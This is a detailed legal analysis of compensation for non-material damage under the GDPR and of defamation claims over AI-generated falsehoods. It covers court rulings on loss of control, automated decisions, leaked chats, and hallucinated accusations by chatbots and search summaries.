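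In October 2025 the General Court awarded 50,000 euros to a person about whom the EU's anti-fraud office had unlawfully disclosed information. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* attributes the higher figure to medical evidence of damage to health and to a university's withdrawal of a professorship offer, in which it referred to the allegations. The two awards suggest that proven consequences affect the sum much more than the right to claim. JD Supra also warns that the second case followed different liability standards, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary GDPR claimant can expect.

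### Brillen Rottler and the provoked infringement

*Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), apparently the CJEU's latest major ruling, concerned a claimant who may have wanted the company to break the law. In March 2023, a man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of an optician in Arnsberg, Germany. Thirteen days later, he asked the company for access to the data it held about him, a right under Article 15 of the GDPR. When the company refused, he insisted and demanded at least 1,000 euros for the refusal.

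The optician asked the local court in Arnsberg to declare that it owed him nothing. It cited reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters according to which he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested access to his data and then claimed compensation. The man replied that his request was a legitimate use of his rights. The court referred eight questions to the CJEU.

**Refusing an abusive request.** A controller may refuse an "excessive" request for access. The CJEU held that even a first request, like this man's to the optician, can be excessive if it is an abuse of rights. The optician has to show that the request, although formally correct, did not serve the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check what happens to their data. It must also show that the man intended to create the conditions for compensation artificially.

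The company must demonstrate the intention "unequivocally". The national court should consider whether the claimant needed to provide his data, why he did so, how soon he asked for access and how he behaved. His record of similar claims also counts, but only if other evidence supports it.

**Compensation without unlawful processing.** The optician had the subscriber's consent to process his data for the newsletter, and its only possible wrong was failing to answer him. Article 82 is ambiguous on whether such a failure can give rise to compensation, because its first paragraph mentions only an infringement, while the second and fourth refer to damage caused by processing.

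The CJEU relied on the first paragraph. When a controller refuses a request for access, correction or erasure, the harm comes from the refusal and not from the processing, so the narrower reading would have left people without compensation for violations of these rights. Any infringement of the GDPR that causes damage can therefore support a claim, even if it involves no processing.

The CJEU also recognises uncertainty about whether a company has processed one's data as non-material damage. The same conditions apply as for fear. The claimant must prove that the uncertainty really troubled them, and the infringement alone does not prove this.

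This may be the most useful part of the ruling for people affected by AI, who often cannot find out whether a developer trained a model on their old forum posts or photographs. If the developer unlawfully ignores a request for access, the person can in principle claim compensation for the uncertainty, without proving that the training data included anything about them. They would still have to persuade a court that the uncertainty bothered them, and the award might be very small.

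**The claimant's own conduct.** The CJEU also held that a claimant's behaviour breaks the causal link between the infringement and the damage if that behaviour was the determining cause and the claimant was free to act differently. Someone who hands over data in order to manufacture a claim has therefore caused their own loss of control or uncertainty and cannot be compensated for it.

The law firm Loschelder (2026) points out that causation is a separate requirement from the defence of abuse. The company must prove abuse, and if it cannot, its refusal was unlawful. But the claim can still fail on causation, and the wording of the ruling suggests that the claimant has to show that his own conduct was not the main cause of the damage. An honest subscriber should be able to show this fairly easily. It will be harder for someone who types personal details into one chatbot after another to sue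 over what the developers do with them.

The CJEU left it to the Arnsberg court to decide whether the man had acted abusively. The ruling protects small businesses from abusive requests, but it gives little protection to a company that ignores thousands of genuine ones.

### Is loss of control damage, or a cause of damage?

The CJEU's rulings leave open the basic question of how two of its positions fit together. The Court says that no damage is too small to be compensated, but also that claimants must prove actual damage distinct from the infringement. These positions are compatible for fear or annoyance, because a person either had the feeling or did not. They are harder to reconcile for loss of control, which is not a feeling and often follows automatically from the infringement.

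Suppose hackers copy the home addresses of two customers from a badly secured shop. One customer worries for weeks, while the other reads the shop's email about the breach and isn't bothered. If losing control of personal data is itself damage, both have a claim, though the first should get more. If it is only a possible cause of damage, the second customer has no claim, because it did that customer no harm.

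The CJEU's wording supports both readings, sometimes within a single paragraph. In *Quirin*, it repeated that EU lawmakers intended the concept of damage to include "mere 'loss of control'" over data. In the next sentence, it said that loss of control may be sufficient "to cause" non-material damage, if the claimant proves that he suffered such damage. Translation adds to the ambiguity, because the judgments appear in all official EU languages and the verbs do not always match.

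*GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) describes a November 2025 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice examined these differences. A French music streaming service had used an outside company to process its users' data. When the contract ended, the company did not delete all its copies, and somebody later offered part of the data for sale on the dark web. The lower German courts found no damage.

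The Federal Court disagreed and confirmed its earlier view that loss of control is damage in itself. It admitted that several of the CJEU's phrases suggest otherwise. But it argued that if loss of control only causes damage, that damage would have to lie somewhere between the loss of control and the additional tangible consequences, which claimants do not need to prove, and it is unclear what it could be. It also relied on judgments in which the CJEU wrote that loss of control may "constitute" damage. The case did not depend on this issue, because the user had also worried about the misuse of his data.

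The argument about an intermediate stage is weaker than it looks, because *Quirin*, decided two months earlier, offers an obvious candidate for that stage, namely negative feelings. On that view, the customer's loss of control makes her anxious, and the anxiety is the damage, even without further consequences such as fraud or illness. This reading is coherent and gives the requirement of proof a purpose.

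The list in the recitals is a better argument for the Federal Court's view. Financial loss and damage to reputation are kinds of damage, and it would be strange if loss of control, listed beside them, were only a cause of damage. Including loss of control would also add little if claimants always had to prove fear or annoyance as well, since the CJEU compensates those anyway.

Allnutt and Becker, lawyers at a firm that advises on such claims, also think the CJEU treats loss of control as damage, and they read *Brillen Rottler* as confirmation. On their reading, the claimant has to show only that he actually lost control of his data and did not cause the loss himself. This is probably the more natural reading of the cases as a whole, but it means that infringement and damage nearly coincide whenever unlawful processing exposes someone's data to outsiders. They would remain distinct for other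 infringements, such as poor security that no hacker has yet exploited or a missing record of processing activities.

A court in the German city of Erfurt gave the CJEU a chance to settle the matter when it asked directly, in a case against Meta, whether a mere, short-term loss of control is non-material damage. The reference was withdrawn, which the CJEU confirmed in February 2026. A month later, in *Brillen Rottler*, the CJEU again combined the two formulas, holding that non-material damage "encompasses" loss of control, provided that the claimant "actually suffered such damage".

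The CJEU has also not explained when a person loses control of their data. Allnutt and Becker suggest that claimants will arguably have to show that a third party gained access to the data, and they doubt whether anyone can lose control of data they had already made public. The Austrian Supreme Court raised a similar doubt in *Österreichische Post*, because the company had not shared its guess about the lawyer's politics. A developer that trains a model on public web pages could use both arguments. On a related objection, the German court was more favourable to claimants. It held that an earlier leak of the same data may reduce the compensation but does not rule out damage from a new leak, because each leak increases the risk.

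The choice between the readings matters most after a very large leak, when few of the people affected will describe their feelings to a judge. Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026) reports comments that Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the CJEU, made in August 2026 about a cyberattack on Latvia's road traffic authority. Ziemele said that all 1.2 million people whose data the attackers stole have a right to compensation for moral harm, even if nobody ever misuses the data. She argued that the harm has already happened because names and identity numbers are part of who people are.

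Ziemele's remark goes further than the rulings. She made it on television, not on behalf of the court, which had required five months earlier that each claimant prove actual damage. If she is right, even 100 euros per person would cost the Latvian authority 120 million euros. If loss of control is only a cause of damage, the authority would owe only those who could prove that the theft had troubled them.

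## What GDPR claims pay and which AI errors they reach

Germany's highest civil court considers about €100 appropriate compensation when someone loses control of ordinary personal data and suffers nothing worse. Reported awards in national courts mostly range from nothing to a few thousand euros. AI users can claim these amounts only if the error that harmed them infringes the GDPR, and many common errors do not.

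### What German courts award

The figure comes from a case about Facebook. Unknown people had entered phone numbers in bulk into its contact-import tool, which revealed the profile belonging to each number. In April 2021, the names and numbers of more than 500 million users appeared online. One German user sued for at least 1,000 euros. A court in Bonn awarded him 250 euros, but an appeal court in Cologne awarded him nothing.

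In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) sent the case back to Cologne, holding that loss of control can be damage even if nobody misuses the data. It suggested about 100 euros in compensation, as Taylor Wessing (2024) reports. A user who also suffers fear or distress can ask for more, but has to prove that harm. About six million Germans were in the same position, and *Kontrollverlust über Facebook-Daten* (2025) calculates that paying each of them 100 euros would come to 600 million euros.

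The judgment may be worth more to the user than 100 euros. The Federal Court let him seek a declaration that Facebook must pay for future damage, requiring only that such damage be possible. If fraudsters later use his number to trick him out of 5,000 euros, he could claim that money too, provided he can trace the fraud to the leak. Article 82 therefore covers a financial loss that the German Civil Code's list of protected interests leaves out. He can also recover the cost of a lawyer if he needed one, which matters when the lawyer costs more than the claim is worth.

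The Bundesgerichtshof was stricter in May 2025. An explosives dealer who sold mainly to security agencies had told his city never to send his data unencrypted. The city agreed, but later sent seven unencrypted faxes to a court, each with his surname and some file numbers. He feared that criminals might intercept one, find his home and rob or kidnap him. The lower courts awarded him 1,000 euros per fax. According to the *Urteil vom 13. Mai 2025* (2025), the appeal court intended the award partly to protect him by deterring further breaches, a purpose that the CJEU has since excluded.

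The Federal Court overturned the entire 7,000-euro award. DLA Piper's *Further judgment on non-material damages for loss of control over personal data* (2025) explains that an unencrypted fax creates only a theoretical possibility of interception, so the man had shown neither a loss of control nor a well-founded fear. He also first mentioned the psychological strain on appeal, which was too late.

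In the music streaming case, decided in November 2025, the risk was real because somebody had offered the data for sale. The Federal Court again sent the case back without setting a sum. According to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), the claim survived even though the data were not especially sensitive, everyone receives spam, and the user had kept his old email address. The law firm, which writes from the defendants' side, objects that if 100 euros is the starting point and every earlier leak reduces it, only a symbolic amount will remain. This is a fair point about people whose email address has leaked many times. In the Facebook case, the Federal Court itself doubted whether single-digit sums would be effective compensation.

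German courts are not generally bound by the Federal Court's decisions in other cases, and they disagree about this one. The appeal court in Nuremberg followed it and saw no need to wait for the CJEU (OLG Nürnberg, *Endurteil v. 27.06.2025*, 2025). A district court in Bremen rejected a claim because the claimant had not explained what his loss of control consisted of, although neither side disputed that the data were on the dark web.

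The lawyer whose claim over unwanted advertising led to the CJEU's *juris* ruling also received no compensation. An appeal court dismissed his claim in March 2026, according to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026). The court accepted that loss of control can be damage, but only where data might realistically spread beyond anyone's control. The lawyer had published his name, title and office address himself, and he said he did not fear misuse by the printer or the postal service.

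More tangible consequences bring only slightly higher awards. In January 2025 the Federal Court left in place 500 euros for a mobile phone customer whose provider had reported her to SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, over a disputed debt (Bundesgerichtshof, *Haftung bei Verstoß gegen die Datenschutzgrundverordnung*, 2025). In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court awarded 400 euros for a less tangible harm. A German had registered for an event through a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a Commission website, which sent his IP address to Meta. The award compensated him for his uncertainty about what happened to the address. The court rejected his claim for a further 800 euros over his request for access to his data. It is hard to see why that uncertainty deserves four times as much as a phone number in the hands of criminals. Until courts agree on a scale, neither side can predict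 the value of a claim over an AI system.

### A threshold of seriousness in the United Kingdom?

The UK kept the GDPR's wording after Brexit, but its courts no longer have to follow new CJEU rulings. A case about pension letters concerns whether they should still do so.

In August 2019 Equiniti, which administered the Sussex Police pension scheme, posted more than 750 benefit statements containing dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries to old addresses. Hundreds of officers sued, mostly because they feared that criminals might read the statements, and those without a medical claim eventually sought £1,250 each. The High Court allowed only 14 claims to continue, because only those officers had an arguable case that somebody had read their statement.

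In *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025), the Court of Appeal reversed this for the other 432. Using the wrong address was enough for an arguable infringement, and the claims did not have to meet any threshold of seriousness. But each officer must still show a reasonable basis for fearing that someone would open the letter and that misuse would follow. The court judges this by what the officer knew at the time.

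Few officers may pass this test. Most people do not open a stranger's letter marked "Private and Confidential", and few officers' former homes are now occupied by criminals. Only 37 of those affected accepted free fraud protection, and no misuse had come to light in nearly six years. One officer had a better case because, he said, his old address belonged to the parents of a former partner, with whom he had quarrelled about money.

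Equiniti appealed to the UK Supreme Court, which heard the case on 7 and 8 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. The court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) lists Lord Leggatt among the five judges. He wrote the judgment in *Lloyd v Google*, which refused compensation for mere loss of control over personal data under the UK's previous data protection act.

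Equiniti wants a threshold partly because English law already has one for the separate wrong of misusing private information. It also relies on the CJEU's adviser in *Österreichische Post*, who thought that compensating mere upset comes close to compensating an infringement without damage. The GDPR's recitals lend some support by mentioning "significant" disadvantages. Harris-Davison's *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries* (2026) reports that businesses fear many trivial claims. Osborne Clarke's *Equiniti and beyond* (2025) notes that such claims are often for only a few hundred pounds, less than a company would spend defending one.

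The argument against a threshold is that Article 82 doesn't contain one, and Parliament chose to keep its wording. The Court of Appeal also thought that the law would be less certain if courts in London and Luxembourg read the same text differently. This seems the better legal argument. The businesses' complaint is about the cost of proceedings, and sending small claims to a cheaper court would address it without leaving a real loss uncompensated.

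The two positions also differ less than the dispute suggests, because unreasonable fears fail under both. A threshold would matter mostly to people with a reasonable but mild reaction. In 2022, one English court awarded £250 for "a very modest degree of distress", which a threshold might have ruled out. DLA Piper reports that Scottish courts have reaffirmed that a threshold exists, so the Supreme Court's ruling should also settle a disagreement within the UK.

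A trial over the hacking of file-transfer software will give a better idea of how much English claims pay. Crane's *Group data breach trial underway in High Court* (2026) reports that the trial was under way on 3 December 2026, with expert evidence on security and testimony from 12 sample claimants.

### False output about a named person

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data, so this requirement covers some hallucinations.

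The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed GDPR complaints against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the date. In March 2025 it complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, in a story that included his real home town and number of children. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published final decision. Both asked regulators for corrections and a fine, and regulators can't award compensation.

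Someone in Holmen's position who sued for money would first have to show that the developer broke the accuracy principle. A developer can argue that it warns users about errors, that a language model produces likely text, and that nobody can yet prevent all errors. In a joint report on ChatGPT in May 2024, European data protection authorities considered warnings useful but not sufficient, because users are likely to take the output as fact. It remains unclear how many errors a developer may leave in place after taking every reasonable step.

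The claim is stronger if the person reports the error and the developer does nothing. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and since *Brillen Rottler* they can claim compensation for damage from an unlawful refusal. A filter that blocks the person's name may stop the false answer, but it is doubtful whether that counts as correction.

Holmen would also have difficulty proving damage. If only he saw the answer, his fear that neighbours might see it resembles the Sussex officers' fear about unopened letters. A court would want to know whether the chatbot gives other people the same answer, which he could test by asking friends to try it. He could also rely on his own shock, since the CJEU did not rule out compensation in *Österreichische Post*, where the guess was not shared. No court appears to have awarded money under Article 82 for something a chatbot made up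 about a person. The closest award is probably the 500 euros for the credit report.

### Decisions by an automated system

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Companies used to be able to answer easily that their software only produced a score and a human made the decision.

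The CJEU largely closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent it a poor score for her. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The ruling therefore covers the company that calculates the score, even though the applicant may have no contract with it. It could also apply to a firm that sells hiring software if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score.

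*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) helps claimants get evidence. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving her a formula is not. If the company that ran the check invokes trade secrets, a regulator or court has to see the information and weigh the company's interests against hers.

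An explanation of this kind could show a rejected applicant that the company denied her an interview because of her postcode. She would still have to prove that a lawful procedure would have got her the job to recover lost wages. Non-material damage is easier to prove, since she needs only to show distress at the way the company made the decision. The causation rule from *Quirin* limits this claim too, because most people are upset mainly about the rejection itself.

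At least one court has reportedly awarded money over credit scoring. In April 2025 a regional court in Bayreuth ordered SCHUFA to pay 3,000 euros, though the judgment was open to appeal. That is 30 times the amount for a leaked phone number, but a poor score can affect a person's applications to one lender after another.

### Leaked chats and training data

Of all AI failures, leaked chatbot conversations fit the existing case law best. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and exposed payment details of about 1.2 percent of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Someone suing over such a leak must show that their own data was exposed and that they lost control of that data or had reason to be afraid. The developer must then prove that its security was adequate, as the Bulgarian tax agency had to.

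Chats often mention illnesses, debts and marital problems, so a German court could well award more than 100 euros for leaked chats. It might award nothing to users who published a conversation themselves. In 2025 some ChatGPT users ticked a box that let search engines find chats they had shared, and OpenAI removed the option after strangers found the chats. Whether those users caused their own loss would depend on how clearly OpenAI explained the option there. No European court appears to have awarded compensation for leaked chats.

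Claims over training data are much weaker. In May 2025 the appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram profiles. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2025) reports that the court's preliminary view was that this was lawful without consent. Meta had informed users, who could object or make their profiles private. A developer that scrapes websites without telling anyone would find it harder to argue that its training was lawful. But the claimant must still show that the training data included theirs, and that they lost control of data they had already put online. The appeal court's reasoning in the advertising case would defeat most such claims.

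If a model reproduces a private address from its training data, the claimant can point to an actual disclosure. Otherwise, the best claim may be for uncertainty, which *Brillen Rottler* made possible. No court seems to have awarded compensation for training alone.

### Amendments under discussion

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. The EU does not appear to have adopted them yet, and they are separate from the AI Act changes that took effect in July 2026. The proposal would not change Article 82, so the rules on damage would stay the same, but it would reduce the number of infringements for which anyone could claim.

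Developers could rely more clearly on their legitimate interests when they train and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. Companies could make automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a human could make them instead. They could also refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which might affect someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The rejected borrower and the person whose posts trained a model would find it harder to sue, but the accuracy principle would remain.

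The UK has already gone further in allowing automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most of them, except those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. The company must inform people, let them contest the decision and let them have a human review it. A British claimant will therefore usually have to show that the company failed to provide one of these safeguards.

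### Wrong advice without personal data

GDPR claims do not help a person who receives wrong information about the world. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a tax return, the error is not about the user, so it does not breach the duty to keep personal data accurate. The user may lose 500 euros and sleep badly for a month but cannot claim compensation under the GDPR, because the harm has to result from an infringement. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about the airline's refund policy, which is not personal data either.

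A user's question may well contain personal data, such as their income, but that does not support a GDPR claim if the developer handled the data lawfully and only the answer was wrong. The GDPR also protects only human beings, so it does not cover a company that a chatbot falsely describes as bankrupt.

Personalised answers are harder to classify. "The deadline is 31 October" is a statement about tax law, but "you have skin cancer", in reply to a photograph, is about the user and is probably personal data. If the diagnosis is false, the user could argue that the developer broke the GDPR's accuracy principle, and claim compensation for the weeks of fear before a doctor corrected it. The developer would reply that the app gave an estimate, not a recorded fact. In an earlier case about residence permits, the CJEU held that a legal analysis of an applicant's situation is not personal data, even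 though it uses such data. On that reasoning, the GDPR might cover the false diagnosis but not "you owe no tax", although either error could seriously harm the user.

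## False statements about people and companies

If a chatbot falsely describes a company as bankrupt, the company has no claim under the GDPR, but it may be able to sue for defamation, the tort of damaging somebody's reputation with a false statement. Tort law protects reputation better than most other non-material interests. English courts long presumed that libel, or written defamation, had harmed its victim, who did not have to prove financial loss or illness. The presumption makes sense because a customer who reads that a builder is a fraud usually hires someone else without telling the builder. Many American states still presume damage when someone is falsely accused of the worst conduct, such as committing a serious crime. German courts can forbid a false statement even if nobody was at fault.

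Since 2013, defamation claimants in England have had to show serious harm to their reputation, actual or likely, and a company must show serious financial loss. The statement must also identify the claimant and reach a third party (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025). American claimants usually have to prove falsity and fault as well. In England the defendant has to prove that the statement is true, and taking care is generally no defence for the main publisher.

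### Who publishes a chatbot's answer

Publication requires only one reader other than the person concerned, so a chatbot's answer to a journalist in a private chat is enough. Someone who asks a chatbot about himself and gets a false accusation has no claim until another person sees it.

Identifying the publisher is harder. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft Legal Statement distinguished primary publishers, which create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, which pass it on and have more protection. The Taskforce was unsure which group the creator of an autonomous system belonged to. In the final version, the question is instead whether a company "participated in, or authorised" the publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). That is more likely if the company reviews the output before publication, or deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the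 public in the course of its business. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the clearest case is a commercial publisher that fills its website with AI-generated text. A developer that has only licensed its model is the least likely to count as a publisher.

Most chatbots fall in between. Nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answers before users do, but answering the public's questions is the company's business. The test seems to fit an AI summary at the top of a search page fairly well, and an answer to a single user less well. Checking the output makes a company more likely to count as a publisher. This is less perverse than it may look, because a company that checks can catch the error, and one that doesn't may lose several defences.

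Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in the United States in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI products, including accusations of rape and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that the statements were true, but it argued that he had not shown who received them. Starbuck replied that two people had approached him about such claims, and that output from Google's AI stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output as evidence.

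In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), allowed the case to go ahead in July 2026, because Delaware law lets a claim past that stage if it could possibly succeed. The number the model gave for its conversations with other users is probably another hallucination, since a language model normally has no access to those conversations. Google's records would be better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

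### Mistaken identity and overstated summaries

Most of the statements in these lawsuits name the claimant and are invented, so there is little doubt about whom they describe or that they are false. Other errors are less clear-cut, as in *Battle v. Microsoft*, where the AI in Microsoft's search engine merged information about two people with similar names, one of them a convicted criminal. A reader would have taken them for one man, so the innocent one was identifiable. A federal court sent the case to arbitration.

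Two newer lawsuits, brought by Sergii Grybniak against Google and X, concern AI summaries that allegedly overstated a court's findings against him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a blog by American law professors, counts them as the eighth and ninth of their kind in the United States. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale but did not decide whether he had committed fraud. He settled without admitting fraud and paid a $100,000 penalty. Grybniak alleges that the companies' AI products said a court had held him responsible for deception. That statement appears to be wrong, but American law disregards minor inaccuracies, and the true story is damaging too. He will have to show that the AI version made him look significantly worse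 than the truth does.

### Warnings that the answer may be wrong

Developers argue that nobody who has read their warnings should take a chatbot's answer as fact. This argument succeeded in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated both that Mark Walters, a radio host, was the foundation's chief financial officer and that the lawsuit accused him of embezzling its money.

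The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the summary without checking it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Riehl had seen the warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Within 90 minutes he knew that this accusation was false. According to AEI, ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not open the link he supplied.

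The decision doesn't establish that such warnings are always enough. If they were, as the law professor Goldman points out, there would be no point in suing over hallucinations. The decision comes from a single trial court, and *Defamation in the AI Age*, an analysis by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes its facts as unlikely to recur. Other readers will be less sceptical than Riehl, and in Delaware a claimant need not prove that the reader believed the statement. Adams also refused to consider Google's warnings before seeing evidence of what they contained and who had seen them.

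Google has made the same argument about AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google made it in a defamation suit brought by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that the overviews said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, apparently a mix-up with the killer in the story. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

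The argument that no reasonable person would believe the output is weaker for search summaries than for a chatbot that has just told the user it cannot open a document. Google offers its overviews so that people can get an answer without reading the pages below, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. People also know that gossip is unreliable, but it can still be defamatory. *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) quotes the American law professor Eugene Volokh making this point.

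### Fault when the developer cannot predict the error

A developer knows that its model will make false statements about some people, but not which people or what the statements will be. In American law, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

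Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because the company knew that it would hallucinate. The court replied that this rule would impose strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every false accusation however much care it took. Walters needed to show what a reasonable developer would have done and that OpenAI had not done it. He offered no such evidence and did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading".

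The court was right that a developer can know about its system's error rate without being careless. But comparing a developer with the rest of the industry is a poor test when there are only a few large developers. Goldman notes that OpenAI essentially sets its own standard. A later claimant could ask more specific questions, such as whether the system could have checked an accusation of crime against its source before displaying it, and what that would have cost.

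A complaint changes the developer's legal position because the developer then knows about a particular falsehood. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggests that continuing to publish after a complaint might amount to actual malice, and stresses that the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements on 14 August. Google objected that the contents of the letters were unknown and that the letters had gone to lawyers, not to the people responsible for the output. Adams left both points for later. Starbuck will eventually have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible acted with actual malice.

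Starbuck also relies on a statement by Google's AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses this theory, which Adams called "sensational" but did not rule out. The theory deserves little weight, for the same reason as the number of users. The letters matter much more, but Google learns nothing about the man with the wounded leg from a letter about an invented assault. Complaints are therefore much more useful for showing fault when a falsehood is repeated than when it is new.

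### Whether Section 230 applies

Section 230 protects platforms only for information that someone else provided, so it is unlikely to cover a developer whose own model invented a criminal conviction. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion with Volokh, argues that the statute does not protect AI-generated content. Google did not invoke Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, and the Georgia court did not rely on it in *Walters*.

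That reading is probably correct for statements the system invents entirely. Section 230 might still protect a developer whose system quotes a false accusation word for word from a web page, because the page's author provided it. When the system presents a regulator's allegation as a court's finding, as Grybniak alleges, the system itself has added the damaging part.

### Proof of damage and the state of the American cases

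Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm, which alone would have defeated his claim. Starbuck alleges that he fears an attack by someone who believes the accusations. Google argued for applying Tennessee law, which does not presume damage, but Adams found that emotional distress can suffice there too. Someone who cannot claim for distress alone in negligence may therefore be able to claim for it in defamation.

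Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has better evidence. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers said they had read in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales. There was no such lawsuit. In March 2025 another customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false.

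The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. Wolf River estimates its damages at 110 to 210 million dollars. The contracts it has specified account for a small fraction of that, so it will have to show that the false statement, rather than ordinary competition, caused the remaining losses.

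Starbuck's earlier dispute with Meta ended without a judgment. He learned from a screenshot posted by a motorcycle dealer that Meta's AI had linked him to the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. One stated aim of his complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), was to deter Meta from harming others in a similar way. The settlement made him an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucinations, which may have affected the product, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

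By late 2026, the main American cases had reached these stages. In mid-November, *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞, checked four of them for further developments.

| Case | Status | Money |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | OpenAI won in May 2025; no known appeal | None |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Settled in August 2025 | Undisclosed |
| *Wolf River v. Google* | Back in state court since January 2026, after Google missed a deadline for moving it to federal court; no known ruling on the merits | $110–210 million estimated by the company |
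| *Starbuck v. Google* | Proceeding since July 2026 | $15 million claimed |
| *Keene v. Google* | Partly proceeding; amended complaint in October 2026 | No award |

No American court appears to have ordered a developer to pay damages for a defamatory hallucination. In 2023, an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had exposed, but he never brought the case.

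### German injunctions against Grok and Google

German claimants have had more success, though they have won court orders rather than damages. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from claiming that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. Grok had posted the claim from its own account on X, and the court treated the claim as xAI's own statement.

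The regional court in Munich gave much more detailed reasons in May 2026. Two publishing companies had found that searching for one company's name with the German word for a fraud scheme produced an AI Overview that confirmed the suspicion. According to the overview, the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and billed them after telephone calls that never took place. The companies sent a letter of complaint on 2 February. Google replied from its complaints address that it could not process the letter and referred them to an online form, which they used. Eight days later, the overview was much the same.

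PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that Google argued it was only collecting other people's information and deserved the leniency that German courts show to search engines. The court disagreed because the overview combined material from several pages into a new text, and some of its claims, such as links between the publishers and other firms, appeared on none of those pages. The court reasoned that the publishers could not have sued the people who wrote those pages for claims they had not made, so nobody would be responsible if Google were not. It also considered ordinary search results, but not AI summaries, indispensable for using the internet.

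The court also rejected Google's argument about warnings. Many people read only the first lines of an answer, and in the court's view, being able to check the links does not excuse a false answer. Search engine users seem more like these readers than like the reader in *Walters*, a journalist with a particular document in front of him.

Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation of the order and must pay 80 percent of the legal costs. The ruling is not final, and Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that Google plans to appeal. An earlier case shows that claimants still have to prove that a statement is false. In September 2025, a court in Frankfurt accepted that Google could be liable for incorrect overviews, but it rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons about an overview of a medical procedure because the text was not false when read as a whole.

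### Which remedy gives a reason to change the model

The Munich publishers obtained their order less than four months after complaining, without proving fault or a lost customer. But the order does not compensate them for the damage already done, and any fine would go to the state. To get compensation, a German company would normally have to prove fault and financial loss, while an individual can also claim for a serious violation of personality rights.

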